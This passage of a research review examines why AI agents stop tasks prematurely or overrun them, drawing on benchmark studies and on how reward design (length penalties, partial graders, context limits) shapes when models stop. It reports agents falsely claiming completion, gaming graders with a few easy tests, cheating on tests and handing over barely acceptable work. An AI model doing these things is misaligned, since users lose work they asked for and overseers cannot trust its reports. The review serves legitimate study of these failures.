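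Some models often reported too soon. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9% of its 1,000 episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Others, such as the open model InternVL3.5-38B, failed to stop. It reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often, in roughly 40% of episodes, but succeeded in 37.1%, compared with 17.4% for InternVL.

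In the ten models that the researchers examined most closely, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress on the task, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Near misses, with more than three-quarters of the task done, were rare or absent. An agent that tracked its progress with only a small error should make most of its false reports near the end of the task. These models therefore either had almost no idea of the state of the task or used the report as a default way to stop. Chen and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

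In another experiment, the researchers told agents after each action whether they were too far from an object or their path was blocked, but not whether the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points and its episodes grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8, which suggests that it had made many of its false reports because it lacked this information. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points, so the missing information explains few of them.

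However, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose by less than one point. It worked longer but still rarely completed the task, so most of the false reports that disappeared were probably wrong statements by an agent that would have failed anyway, not early stops in the strict sense.

### Progress reports during a task

Wang and colleagues asked for progress reports throughout a task instead of only at the end. In their version of the telecom help desk, the agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, about to act, partly done, or complete. The researchers worked out the true stage from the state of the simulated system.

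GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged at least 87% of messages correctly before they acted and after the task was complete. In the middle of the task, they tagged only 5.8–11.5% correctly. Across the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong tags at that stage were for an earlier stage, and 10–18% marked the task as complete.

Most of these errors would make an agent continue, but the rest could still end many runs early. Based on the figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, roughly 9–17% of mid-task reports claimed completion. If each such claim ended the run and the errors were independent, about 60% of runs would end within ten reports even at the lower rate.

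The tags did not control the run in this test, and they may not show what the model believed. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded although both of its mid-task tags were wrong. Wang and colleagues let a similar marker control short scripted jobs, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. Only 1.6% of those runs ended with a premature claim of completion, while 22.7% ended because the agent left out the marker.

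Newer models make the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right in 74–100% of mid-task reports but only 48–64% of reports after completion, where every wrong report named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra's figures ignore a formatting error that made its tags invalid. If the tags reflect judgement, these models should continue past the end of a task more often than they stop early, at least on help-desk tasks. But some of them may have read "complete" as "the customer's problem is solved", which isn't true when the correct outcome is to transfer the customer to a person.

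The wording of a task's remaining steps can matter even more. In the scripted tests, the researchers removed a tool the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same amount of work remained. The models may have understood "complete" to mean that their own part was over. An agent that gets stuck could interpret "complete" the same way even if no one has reassigned the work.

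### Imagined verification

*NL2Repo-Bench* offers a more specific hypothesis for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act. Qwen3-Thinking ended about half of its library-building tasks early, and the paper suggests that its reasoning led it to conclude that its code was correct and did not need to be run. The paper calls this a "hallucination of verification".

The tool counts are only weak evidence for this. Qwen3-Thinking ran about 9 shell commands per task, while Qwen3-Instruct, a related model without the long reasoning, ran about 33. But Qwen3-Thinking also edited much less. The two models made a similar number of editor calls per shell command (2.3 for Qwen3-Thinking and 1.9 for Qwen3-Instruct), so Qwen3-Thinking checked less mainly because it did less of everything. Shell commands also include routine file handling, so the gap in test runs could be larger.

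Qwen3-Thinking also never used the task-list tool, while Qwen3-Instruct used it 554 times over the 104 tasks. Qwen3-Thinking may therefore have lost track of parts it had not started, which is a different mistake from hallucinating that finished code had passed its tests. Requiring the agent to produce a real test log before it can finish would catch the hallucinated test results but could easily miss the unstarted parts.

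### Coding agents that continue after the fix

On smaller coding tasks, agents often keep working well after they have solved the problem. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. The table gives medians for SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Step of first correct fix | Further steps | Share of run after the fix |
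|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2 also worked through a set of issues in nine programming languages. Across both sets, a median of 35% to 60% of steps came after the first correct fix.

These extra steps may have been reasonable, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and had to gather their own evidence that the fix worked. Verification made up 48–63% of the steps, and in most settings only 2–6% changed the source code again. The agents seem to have treated the fix as probably complete and kept checking it. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, a later edit broke it and the run ended unsolved.

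The study also can't show how often agents stop too soon, because the medians cover only runs that ended with a correct fix. Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. If it stopped early on some of the others, those runs are not in the table.

### Does the type of task explain the difference?

A bug fix is much easier to recognise as finished than a new library. The agent can reproduce the fault, change a few lines and see the fault disappear. In 82% of the Qwen3-Coder runs that reached a correct fix, the first edit was already correct, so the agent had little unfinished work to overlook. A library has many parts, and the tests an agent writes for the parts it has built don't cover the ones it forgot.

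Longer tasks also give a model more chances to stop too early. If the chance of a wrong stop is 1% at each step, 74% of runs would get through the 30 steps before Qwen3-Coder's typical fix, but only 13% would get through 200 steps. A model could therefore mostly overrun on bug fixes and mostly stop early on large builds, even if its judgement is equally good on both.

This fits the user's report that early stops were worst on big, difficult tasks. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the same user also includes tasks that are hard to check. But none of these studies ran the same model on both short and long tasks of the same kind, so differences between models could explain part of the contrast.

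Errors in both directions show that models often can't tell finished from unfinished work, but not why a particular model leans one way. An agent's decision to stop depends on how accurately it estimates its progress and how confident it must be before stopping. Poor estimates produce both kinds of error, while a length penalty or a habit from chat examples could lower the confidence required. In the simulated house, Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL3.5-38B were both poor at ending episodes correctly, but they erred in opposite directions on the same tasks, presumably because of something in their training.

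### Stopping with the failures in view

Some agents stop even though they can see that work remains. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software tasks with time limits of two to ten hours. Near the end of its time on one task, building a C compiler, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that 778 of the 780 visible tests passed and submitted the compiler as final. The benchmark gives no credit for a partly working compiler, so the run scored zero.

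The same model mistakenly thought it had finished another task, an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format for browsers. Its own test program reported 34,212 passes and no failures, so it submitted the work with full confidence. But the official tests included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected, and the model's test program had silently accepted them. The model had good reason to think this work was finished, unlike in the compiler run, where it had a count of two failures.

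Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the failed runs from ten of the tasks and sort them by cause.

| Main cause | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code that was wrong or did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Cheating on the tests | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | 21 | 4.0% |

The 7.6% probably understates how often agents chose to stop with work unfinished. Each run has only one label, and broken code takes priority over premature termination, so an agent that handed in a half-built program could be counted under broken code instead. The judge also found some weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of the 526 runs, including nearly all those that ran out of time. Weak testing is therefore little evidence that an agent stopped because it mistook unfinished work for finished work.

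Whether the compiler agent was right to submit when its budget was nearly used up depends on what happens to unsubmitted work. If that work is lost, an agent should use its last steps to hand over its best version, with a clear list of what still fails. In *SWE-Marathon*, however, the score depends on the files as they stand at the end, and the compiler would score zero unless every test passed. The agent therefore had nothing to lose by saving a copy of the working version and using the remaining time on the two failures.

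The agent may not have known this, because Desai and colleagues did not tell agents the time limit. The shortage of time is therefore a poor explanation for why this one stopped, but it does affect how much the agent lost by stopping. It might not have fixed the two failures in the few minutes left, and it also had to pass a hidden set of tests. The case shows that a model can stop with known failures, but it is a doubtful example of an early stop in the strict sense.

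Another reply is that the agent correctly identified two failing tests but wrongly concluded that it couldn't fix them, so it misjudged its prospects instead of its progress. The same mistake could explain the Opus runs in which the model noted an unmet criterion, stopped anyway, and made progress when the user told it to continue. But if "misjudgement" covers any mistaken belief that might justify stopping, almost no early stop could count against this explanation. It is more useful if the model states its low expectations before it decides to stop, and if better evidence about what it can still achieve makes it continue.

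*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, a practitioner's account by Fu, describes agents that reason about which tests the evaluation will probably run, write a few easy ones and declare the task done once those pass. This behavior is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Such an agent may be judging its progress quite accurately, but towards passing a grader rather than doing what the user asked. Training with graders that check only part of a task would reinforce this behavior.

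One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* agrees with the post's claim that models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Such an admission may mean that the model had already detected the gap when it stopped, or that the question led it to check its work again, which it should have done before stopping.

### The missing cases of absurd thoroughness

The user also never saw an agent make the opposite error of being unreasonably thorough. According to this argument, if early stops came from noisy judgement, some agents should also continue long after they have finished.

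That doesn't follow if the errors are independent. To overrun by ten steps, an agent has to fail ten times in a row to notice that the work is done. If it fails 20% of the time, this happens in about one job in ten million. Small overruns are also easy to overlook. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically took ten more steps after a correct fix, and few users would object to that.

But real errors don't seem independent from one step to the next. Laguna-XS.2 typically continued for 57 steps after its first correct fix, and InternVL3.5-38B wandered around the house until its steps ran out. If misjudgements persist like this, long overruns should be common enough for a heavy user to notice some. One user saw none in Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which suggests that those models were biased towards stopping, but this is a small sample, and another user found the same models too ready to continue.

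The effect of instructions is also hard to explain this way. An emphatic request to be thorough should make an agent require more confidence before it stops, so an agent that would otherwise stop when 90% sure it had finished should keep working. The request wouldn't prevent a stop by an agent that is falsely certain it has finished, but an agent that has just recorded that the user's criterion isn't met can hardly be certain the work is done.

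## How reward can teach a model to stop

If rollouts that stop early score higher on average than rollouts that continue, reinforcement learning teaches the model to stop early, whether or not it can tell that work remains. This could explain why some Opus runs stopped right after the model noted an unmet criterion. Poor judgement of progress doesn't explain those stops well.

### The break-even price

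Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the reward deducts *c* for every token. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance that the work passes if the model stops after *n* tokens. Stopping there earns *p*(*n*) − *cn* on average. Working for another *k* tokens earns more if

*p*(*n* + *k*) − *p*(*n*) > *ck*,

which means that the gain in success has to exceed the cost of the extra tokens. If no value of *k* satisfies this, the reward favours stopping.

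Suppose 20,000 more tokens would raise the chance of passing from 0.60 to 0.70. The gain is 0.10, so the break-even penalty is 0.005 per 1,000 tokens. At a penalty of 0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the total penalty is 0.04, so the extra work is worth doing. At 0.01, the total is 0.20, and the model gets more reward by stopping.

The user may value the work quite differently. If a finished job is worth $100 and 20,000 tokens cost 50 cents (both invented figures), the tokens are worth buying if they raise the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. A token penalty of 0.01 teaches the model to skip work that costs this user 50 cents and adds $10 in expected value.

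Training can teach the model to stop without the model calculating any of this. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the token penalty is 0.01 and the group has 16 rollouts, of which half stop at the 0.60 point and half continue. The rollouts that continue average 0.50 after the penalty for their extra tokens. In about a third of such groups, they would still score higher on average by chance, but over many groups stopping becomes more likely.

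### Who pays the penalty

Length penalties come in several forms, and the differences matter for unfinished work. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the basic version, in which a correct answer of *n* tokens earns 1 − *cn* and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length.

Under this formula, a model whose current work is certain to fail has no incentive to stop. Stopping earns 0, while continuing earns more than 0 on average if there is any chance of a pass, at least until *cn* reaches 1. The penalty only discourages extra work on something that might already pass. In the example above, the break-even penalty falls from 0.00625 per 1,000 tokens after 20,000 tokens to about 0.0042 after 100,000, because a later pass earns less.

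If a length penalty also applies to failed rollouts, the best response to a task that will probably fail is to fail quickly. For a length penalty to explain the Opus runs that stopped with a known gap, it probably has to apply to failures too, or the grader has to give credit for unfinished work.

Other penalties compare a rollout's length with that of its group. According to Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, the developers of Kimi k1.5 penalised the longer responses among several to the same input. Ning and colleagues changed this so that only correct answers pay, to avoid discouraging effort on difficult questions. Their version adds

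*λ* × (mean length − *n*) / (longest − shortest)

to the reward of each correct answer, where the mean, longest and shortest lengths are those of the correct answers in the group. Shorter answers gain, longer ones lose, and the adjustments sum to zero.

Devoto and colleagues suspected that a penalty for overly long rollouts had taught Kimi K3, a later model in the series, to compact its history early. If that penalty starts only above some length, it doesn't encourage the model to stop a run of ordinary length. The k1.5 penalty has no such threshold because it compares answers within a group, and some are always longer than others. Whether Kimi K3's penalty could cause early stops therefore depends on where it starts and whether it applies to failed rollouts.

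### What penalties have done to reasoning

Peng and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, on 2,470 competition mathematics questions. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers, and for another they also applied a fixed length penalty. The table gives accuracy on four tests, from grade-school questions to a hard competition, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

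| Test | Before training | Correctness only | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2% (1,683) | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) |
| MATH500 | 85.0% (4,662) | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) |
| AMC23 | 71.8% (7,945) | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) |
| AIME25 | 21.9% (12,158) | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) |

On GSM8K, the copy with the penalty wrote a quarter as much as the original model and got more questions wrong, evidently because it stopped reasoning too early. A second model's score on the same test fell by almost ten points as its answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. The two copies in the table also used different training algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap between them.

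In Peng and colleagues' results, the copy trained with a fixed penalty scored 9 points lower on the easiest test than the copy trained for correctness only, and less than 2 points lower on each of the others. They argue, however, that a fixed penalty does the most damage on hard problems, which need long reasoning.

The way GRPO scales its scores probably explains this. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the scores differ only by length, and an answer of *n* tokens ends up with

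(mean length − *n*) / (standard deviation of length).

The penalty coefficient *c* cancels out, so a tiny penalty pushes towards short answers as hard as a large one, except for the effect of a small constant that many programs add to the divisor. Groups with only correct answers are common on easy questions, so training keeps shortening those answers until mistakes appear.

Ning and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a one-billion-parameter model that reasons in internal states instead of words and uses a classifier after each step to determine whether to stop. The penalty's coefficient, *λ*, was only 0.0001, and the penalty applied only when every answer in the group was correct. In mixed groups, longer correct answers received a bonus with a coefficient a thousand times larger. Even so, one version went from six reasoning steps to fewer than two without losing accuracy.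 Another went from about eight steps to two, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%.

A length penalty doesn't have to cause this harm. Peng and colleagues designed one that compares lengths only among correct answers and shrinks when few answers in the group are correct. With it, the model scored 85.0% on GSM8K using 1,211 tokens and 26.5% on AIME25 using 9,616. Its accuracy was about the same as or slightly better than with training for correctness only, and it wrote much less text.

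### From short training tasks to long jobs

A fixed penalty per token can be harmless on short training tasks and still make long ones unrewarding. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and every 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.002. A training task that needs 20,000 tokens for a 90% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.04. A job that needs a million tokens for the same chance has a penalty of 2.00, twice the reward for a pass. If the penalty also applies to failed rollouts, the best policy on that job is to stop at once. At this rate, no job longer than 500,000 tokens is worth finishing, even if it is certain to pass.

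The penalty in Ning and colleagues' formula avoids this problem, since it can never exceed *λ*, however long the task is.

But the model may never see a million-token job in training, and then neither formula directly determines what it does on one. It applies whatever it learned from short tasks, where several rules could have earned the same reward. A model that learned to stop when every requirement is met would finish the long job. One that learned to stop when the last few thousand tokens brought little progress would quit in the first difficult stretch. One that learned to stop after about 20,000 tokens would quit with 98% of the work undone.

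Pass-or-fail grading makes this worse. Suppose a job takes ten stretches of 20,000 tokens, and the chance of passing stays at zero until the last stretch raises it to 90%. At a penalty of 0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the whole job has a total penalty of 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.90, so under the stopping rule the model should do it. But the calculation includes that reward only if *k* covers the whole remaining job. If the model had learned from short tasks to look 20,000 tokens ahead, its calculation would include a penalty and no gain, and it would stop at the start.

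This would fit the user's report that early stops were worst on large, difficult jobs and after stretches without progress. But it is only one way a model might generalise from short tasks, and we would also expect more early stops on longer jobs because they give the model more chances to misjudge its progress.

### Changing the reward for "done"

The most direct experiment on reward and stopping comes from image generation. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, a model that can generate and examine images. BAGEL draws an image for a request such as "a clock below a tv", inspects it, and then either edits it, up to three times, or ends the run with the action DONE. During training, a separate program checks each image, but the model never sees the outcome of this check.

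The main reward deducts 0.5 if the model says DONE on a wrong image and adds nothing if it says DONE on a correct one. Let *q* be the model's confidence that the current image is correct. Stopping then has an expected penalty of 0.5(1 − *q*). Editing has no such penalty, so stopping matches it only when *q* = 1.

In the other version, the researchers added a bonus *b* for saying DONE on a correct image and a deduction *e* for editing an image that is already correct. Stopping now earns *bq* − 0.5(1 − *q*), and editing earns −*eq*. The two are equal when

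*q* = 0.5 / (0.5 + *b* + *e*).

Fan and colleagues put the new break-even confidence at 0.5, which requires *b* + *e* = 0.5. They set the deduction *e* to 0.5, which meets this requirement without any bonus. Adding a bonus would lower the break-even point, to one third if the bonus were 0.5. The paper doesn't give the size of the bonus, so the true figure may be below 0.5.

These formulas also leave out what an edit does to the image. In the main training run, edits fixed 61% of the images that were wrong at first and spoiled 9% of those that were correct. Including both effects lowers the break-even confidence under the main reward from 1 to slightly above 0.9, which is still far higher than under the other reward.

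The researchers trained both versions for 500 updates from the same starting model, with the same prompts and random seed. On 553 test prompts, the model trained with the main reward used all three edits every time and reached 82% accuracy. The model trained with the additional terms reached 79%, and 112 of its 116 failures were cases where it output DONE on a wrong image.

### How much the early stops cost

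Most of those 112 images would probably have stayed wrong even with more edits. The model with the main reward used every edit and still got about 100 images wrong, so the net difference is only around 17. More edits would have fixed somewhat more images than that, because the net figure also subtracts the correct images that extra edits spoil. If edits repaired and spoiled images at the same rates as in the main run, the number fixed could be as high as about 50. The rest of the 112 were mistaken claims of success, but not early stops in the strict sense.

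A gap of three points with a single seed could also be partly chance. Chance can't explain the change in stopping, since one model never stopped before the limit and the other did so on at least 112 images. Only the reward changed, so the experiment shows that reward can produce this kind of stopping. It can't show whether the bonus or the deduction for editing mattered more, because the researchers added both at once.

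The main reward is biased too. It favours continuing, because it gives a bonus when several edits in a row improve the image. As a result, the model never learned when to stop, and the three-edit limit ended every run. A reward that favoured neither stopping nor continuing might have led to stopping rates somewhere in between.

The main run also shows how quickly reward can replace a habit learned from examples. After supervised training on 29,529 example trajectories, the model made 1.65 edits on average. After only 100 reinforcement learning updates (3,200 rollouts), it made three every time. The supervised model had lost little accuracy by stopping early, though. When the researchers forced it to make all three edits, its accuracy stayed at 72%.

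The model's ability to recognise a correct image barely changed. Fan and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to predict whether an image was correct. The classifier scored 0.81 before reinforcement learning and 0.82 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that reward changed how confident the model had to be before it stopped, rather than how well it judged the image. They don't report the same test for the model with the additional terms.

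Models also accept wrong images even without such a bonus. GPT-5.5, acting as an outside critic for the untrained BAGEL, accepted 67 of 163 wrong images without requesting an edit.

### When the grader checks only part of the task

Reward can favour early stopping even without a length penalty or a bonus for stopping. Suppose a user asks for features A and B, but the grader tests only A. Once A works, further work can't raise the score, so *p*(*n*) stays flat. Any pressure to use fewer tokens then favours stopping. Without that pressure, the reward favours neither building B nor skipping it, and what the model does depends on its earlier habits.

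Continuing usually also carries a risk, because work on B can break A. If that happens in 3% of attempts, continuing lowers the reward by 0.03 on average and gains nothing. This has much the same effect as a length penalty, even though the reward doesn't penalize tokens directly. A 3% risk is realistic, given how often later edits broke a correct fix in Cim and colleagues' study.

One reply to the user's account claimed, on hearsay, that partial graders are common in reinforcement learning. Fu reports seeing related behaviour first-hand while training and evaluating large agents. Besides the coding agents that write a few easy tests and stop when those pass, Fu describes agents on office-style tasks that guess roughly what the user expects and hand over something barely acceptable after a few steps, although they could have done much better. These agents don't tamper with the tests or hard-code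 the expected answers, so monitoring for cheating doesn't catch them.

This can happen when an agent writes its own tests, as in an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind's work on a training method called MONA. The agent writes a test that checks that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The code passes the agent's test but fails most of the hidden ones.

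Fu thinks the agents work towards a grader whose standards they have guessed. But if training graders checked only a few things, an agent could learn to stop after a few easy tests without forming any idea of the grader. Fu gives no counts or controlled comparisons and says the cause is still unclear. Fu also says that the behaviour tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, and that a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, or better supervised examples, can reduce it a lot. These remedies show that the agents can do more work, but they don't explain why the agents stopped.

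Fu borrows the term "agentic laziness" from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, along with its definition, which covers stopping prematurely, incomplete answers and cutting corners. That passage is about context limits and doesn't mention graders. Agentic rollouts in reinforcement learning were reaching the end of the context window more often, and Anthropic says that training the model with its running token count, along with other measures, effectively limited laziness. The passage confirms that Anthropic saw the behaviour in its models, but it doesn't support Fu's explanation of the cause.

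### Dividing by length

The training algorithm can also favour short answers by itself. The version of GRPO that Peng and colleagues describe averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. Bai and colleagues avoided this kind of averaging in instruction tuning because it hurt long outputs.

In GRPO, every answer has an advantage *A*, its score relative to the group, which is positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. Each token in an answer of *n* tokens gets a weight of *A*/*n*. If two correct answers both have an advantage of 1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, each token gets a weight of 0.001 in the short answer and 0.0001 in the long one. The stop token is weighted the same way, so training reinforces stopping after the short answer ten times as strongly.

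If both answers are wrong, each with an advantage of −1, training discourages the short answer's stop token ten times as strongly as the long one's. Dividing by length therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

Length normalisation should push a model towards shorter outputs when most of its attempts pass and longer ones when most fail. It is therefore a weak explanation for early stops on hard jobs, unless the grader checks only part of the work and passes unfinished attempts. Short, incomplete rollouts would then count as correct and get the strongest reinforcement.

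### Rewards that make runs longer

Other rewards encourage length. Preference training, a common way to train chat models, rewards answers preferred by people or by a model trained on people's choices. If raters mistake length for thoroughness, longer answers get more reward, and chat models trained this way have long had a reputation for padding. But a model that learns to write longer answers won't necessarily keep working longer as an agent.

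*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to fix software issues, is a better comparison for agents. It compared ordinary training, in which only the final tests count, with a method that also credits each step for progress, such as opening a relevant file or making another test pass. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and measured the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Issues fixed | Mean turns | Mean tokens written |
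|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.6% | 79.6 | 47,426 |
| Final tests only | 58.2% | 113.5 | 29,447 |
| Final tests and credit for progress | 63.8% | 81.8 | 25,825 |

When the final tests were the only reward, the number of turns per run rose by 43%. The agent wrote less in each turn, about 260 tokens instead of 600, so its total output fell. Measuring only output tokens could therefore make it look as if training had taught the agent to stop sooner. The number of turns also rose on a second set of issues and when a larger model built whole libraries for *NL2Repo-Bench*.

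Another run with only the final tests as reward averaged 115.5 turns. In that run, a fix that passed the tests but hit the turn or context limit earned 0.6 instead of 1. The average rose even though the reward mildly penalized reaching the limit.

Cui and colleagues didn't count early stops, so some could have occurred even though the average number of turns rose. More turns aren't always useful. The agent given credit for progress fixed more issues in fewer turns, and on *NL2Repo-Bench* it averaged 90 turns and scored 33.1, compared with 124 turns and 28.0 for the agent trained only on the final tests. But if reinforcement learning taught agents to stop early whatever the reward, these runs should have become shorter. An explanation based on reward therefore has to identify something specific that rewarded stopping, such as a penalty for using tokens, a bonus for finishing or a grader that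 missed part of the work.

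## When the context limit acts through the reward

A context limit can cause training to reward early stopping even if the developer never sets a length penalty. Suppose an agent trains without compaction in a window of 64,000 tokens, and a rollout scores zero if it fills the window before the agent submits its work. Using more tokens doesn't lower the score until the window is full, but near the end each further step raises the risk of scoring zero. Submitting early can therefore score higher on average than continuing.

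Either a larger context window or a different score for rollouts that exceed the limit would remove the incentive to stop early, so the reward and the limit cause the stop together.

### Submit now or risk the overflow

Suppose the agent has used 90% of its window and has built seven of ten requested features. The grader gives equal credit for each feature, so submitting now earns 0.7. Finishing the other three would earn 1, but there is a 40% risk that the window fills up first. With a score of zero for overflow, continuing is worth

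0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6,

so the reward favours handing in unfinished work. At any risk above 30%, stopping pays.

With the same limit but a strict pass-or-fail grader, continuing is the better choice, because stopping with seven of ten features done earns 0 and continuing is still worth 0.6. As with a token penalty, the limit rewards stopping early only if unfinished work can score, either through partial credit or because the grader checks only part of the task.

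A penalty for submitting nothing changes this slightly. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a training method for small open models. In its software-repair experiment, a run that ended without a usable patch scored −0.2, while a wrong patch scored 0. If an agent has a chance *s* of completing a correct patch and otherwise ends with none, continuing is worth *s* − 0.2(1 − *s*). When *s* is below one in six, this is negative, and the agent scores higher on average by submitting a patch it knows is incomplete.

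### What developers do with overlong rollouts

Developers have several ways to treat a rollout that reaches the limit. The table applies four of them to the ten-feature example, assuming the agent completes no more features before an overflow. Stopping now earns 0.70 in every case.

| Rollout that reaches the limit | Value of continuing | Stopping pays if the overflow risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
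| Scores zero | 0.60 | 30% |
| Submits its current work for half credit | 0.74 | 46% |
| Submits its current work for full credit | 0.88 | never |
| Stays out of the update | 1.00 | never |

The last row is 1.00 because the average includes only the rollouts that finished in time, which removes the risk of running out of context from the calculation. But leaving out the other rollouts also means that training doesn't discourage an agent from working until the limit without submitting, or reinforce good work that needed more room.

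Another option is a graded deduction that begins before the limit. Suppose it rises linearly from 0 at 80% of the window to 1 at the limit. An agent that finishes all ten features at 90% earns 0.5, while one that submits seven features at 80% earns 0.7. This rewards stopping early even when the whole job would have fitted. Stops should then cluster where the deduction begins, at about 51,000 tokens in a window of 64,000.

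A training program can also interrupt the model with a message that time is up. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) does this with reasoning models. Each rollout has 12,288 tokens for reasoning and another 2,048 for the solution. If the reasoning runs too long, the program appends a phrase that ends it, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

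If the grader scores that answer like any other, training gives the model no incentive to stop before the limit, but it does give the model practice at wrapping up unfinished reasoning on cue. A model trained this way might also wrap up when it sees other messages about remaining room, such as a token countdown, though this is a conjecture. If the update includes the inserted phrase, the model also learns to write the phrase itself.

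### Zero reward above 4,000 tokens

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied the harshest of these rules in *DLER*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics questions and gave zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. For about half the questions early in training, all 16 of the model's answers scored zero, mainly because all 16 were too long.

The model learns almost nothing from such questions, because GRPO updates it only on differences in score. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct and short enough, all 16 fail in 44% of groups. When exactly one succeeds, GRPO's usual scaling gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and gives each of the others about −0.26. Training then strongly reinforces whatever the successful answer did, including stopping in time.

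Later in training, the model got nearly 40% of the questions right in all 16 attempts. In a run that kept these questions in the batch, the average answer length settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of what the limit allowed. Liu and colleagues then discarded every question whose 16 answers all scored the same and drew new ones until the batch was full. With this change, the length fell quickly at first and then grew until it reached the limit.

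The limit and the penalty were the same in both runs, so they alone don't determine where a model learns to stop; the mix of questions also matters. Liu and colleagues think that the first run overfitted to easy questions, for which short answers were enough. But when all the answers to a question get the same score, the reward doesn't favour any of them, so the pull towards brevity must have come mostly from questions with mixed results. Discarding questions whose answers all scored the same allowed training to include more questions with mixed results, including harder ones that needed longer answers.

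The complete method shortened answers by over 70% and recovered the accuracy the model had lost under plain GRPO. So the model mostly learned to reason more briefly rather than give up. But the study measured length and accuracy, and averages can hide hard questions on which the model stopped too soon.

### Agents that finished but didn't submit

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem with coding agents in *SWE-Master*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to fix software issues within 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts hit a limit. Some agents kept writing and revising tests and never submitted a patch. These rollouts received zero reward, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

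When the researchers later tested the patches, 24.3% of the truncated rollouts had already fixed the issue, or about 5% of all rollouts at that stage. Scoring these rollouts zero gave the agents a clear incentive to submit sooner, but training broke down before they learned to. Even a clear incentive may therefore have little effect if training is unstable.

Song and colleagues solved this by automatically submitting the agent's current patch at the limit, for half the normal reward. They also tried leaving truncated rollouts out of the update. By their account, the developers of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, found that this made training more stable. In SWE-Master, the same approach made the reward decline until training collapsed.

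Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting points. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without supervised tuning and used simpler tasks, while SWE-Master had first learned from long example runs. Their comparison can't confirm this explanation because it changes only how training treats truncated rollouts. But SWE-Master's agents were already testing endlessly, and leaving out truncated rollouts would do nothing to discourage that, which may be part of the reason the approach failed.

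Runs became longer when forced submissions earned half reward. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent averaged 93.6 turns after supervised tuning and 111.2 after reinforcement learning, and its score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. After reinforcement learning, its runs most often ended between turns 120 and 140, with a limit of 150.

The reward plausibly explains that peak. Extra turns carry no penalty until the limit, where the reward for a correct patch halves, so the best policy is to keep checking while it might help and submit shortly before turn 150. Length normalisation can't be the cause, because Song and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead of each rollout's length.

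During training, the harness also showed the agent how many turns were left after every turn. The agent may have learned to respond to that number, in which case the peak would move if the number changed. Harder issues also take more turns, so the shape of the distribution is not due to the reward alone. These runs are also poor examples of early stopping, since the agent used most of its turns and its score barely improved when the cap rose from 125 to 150.

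### When the limit rises after training

An incentive to finish before a context limit is harmless if the same limit applies later, but it becomes a problem if the model still stops as early when the limit is higher.

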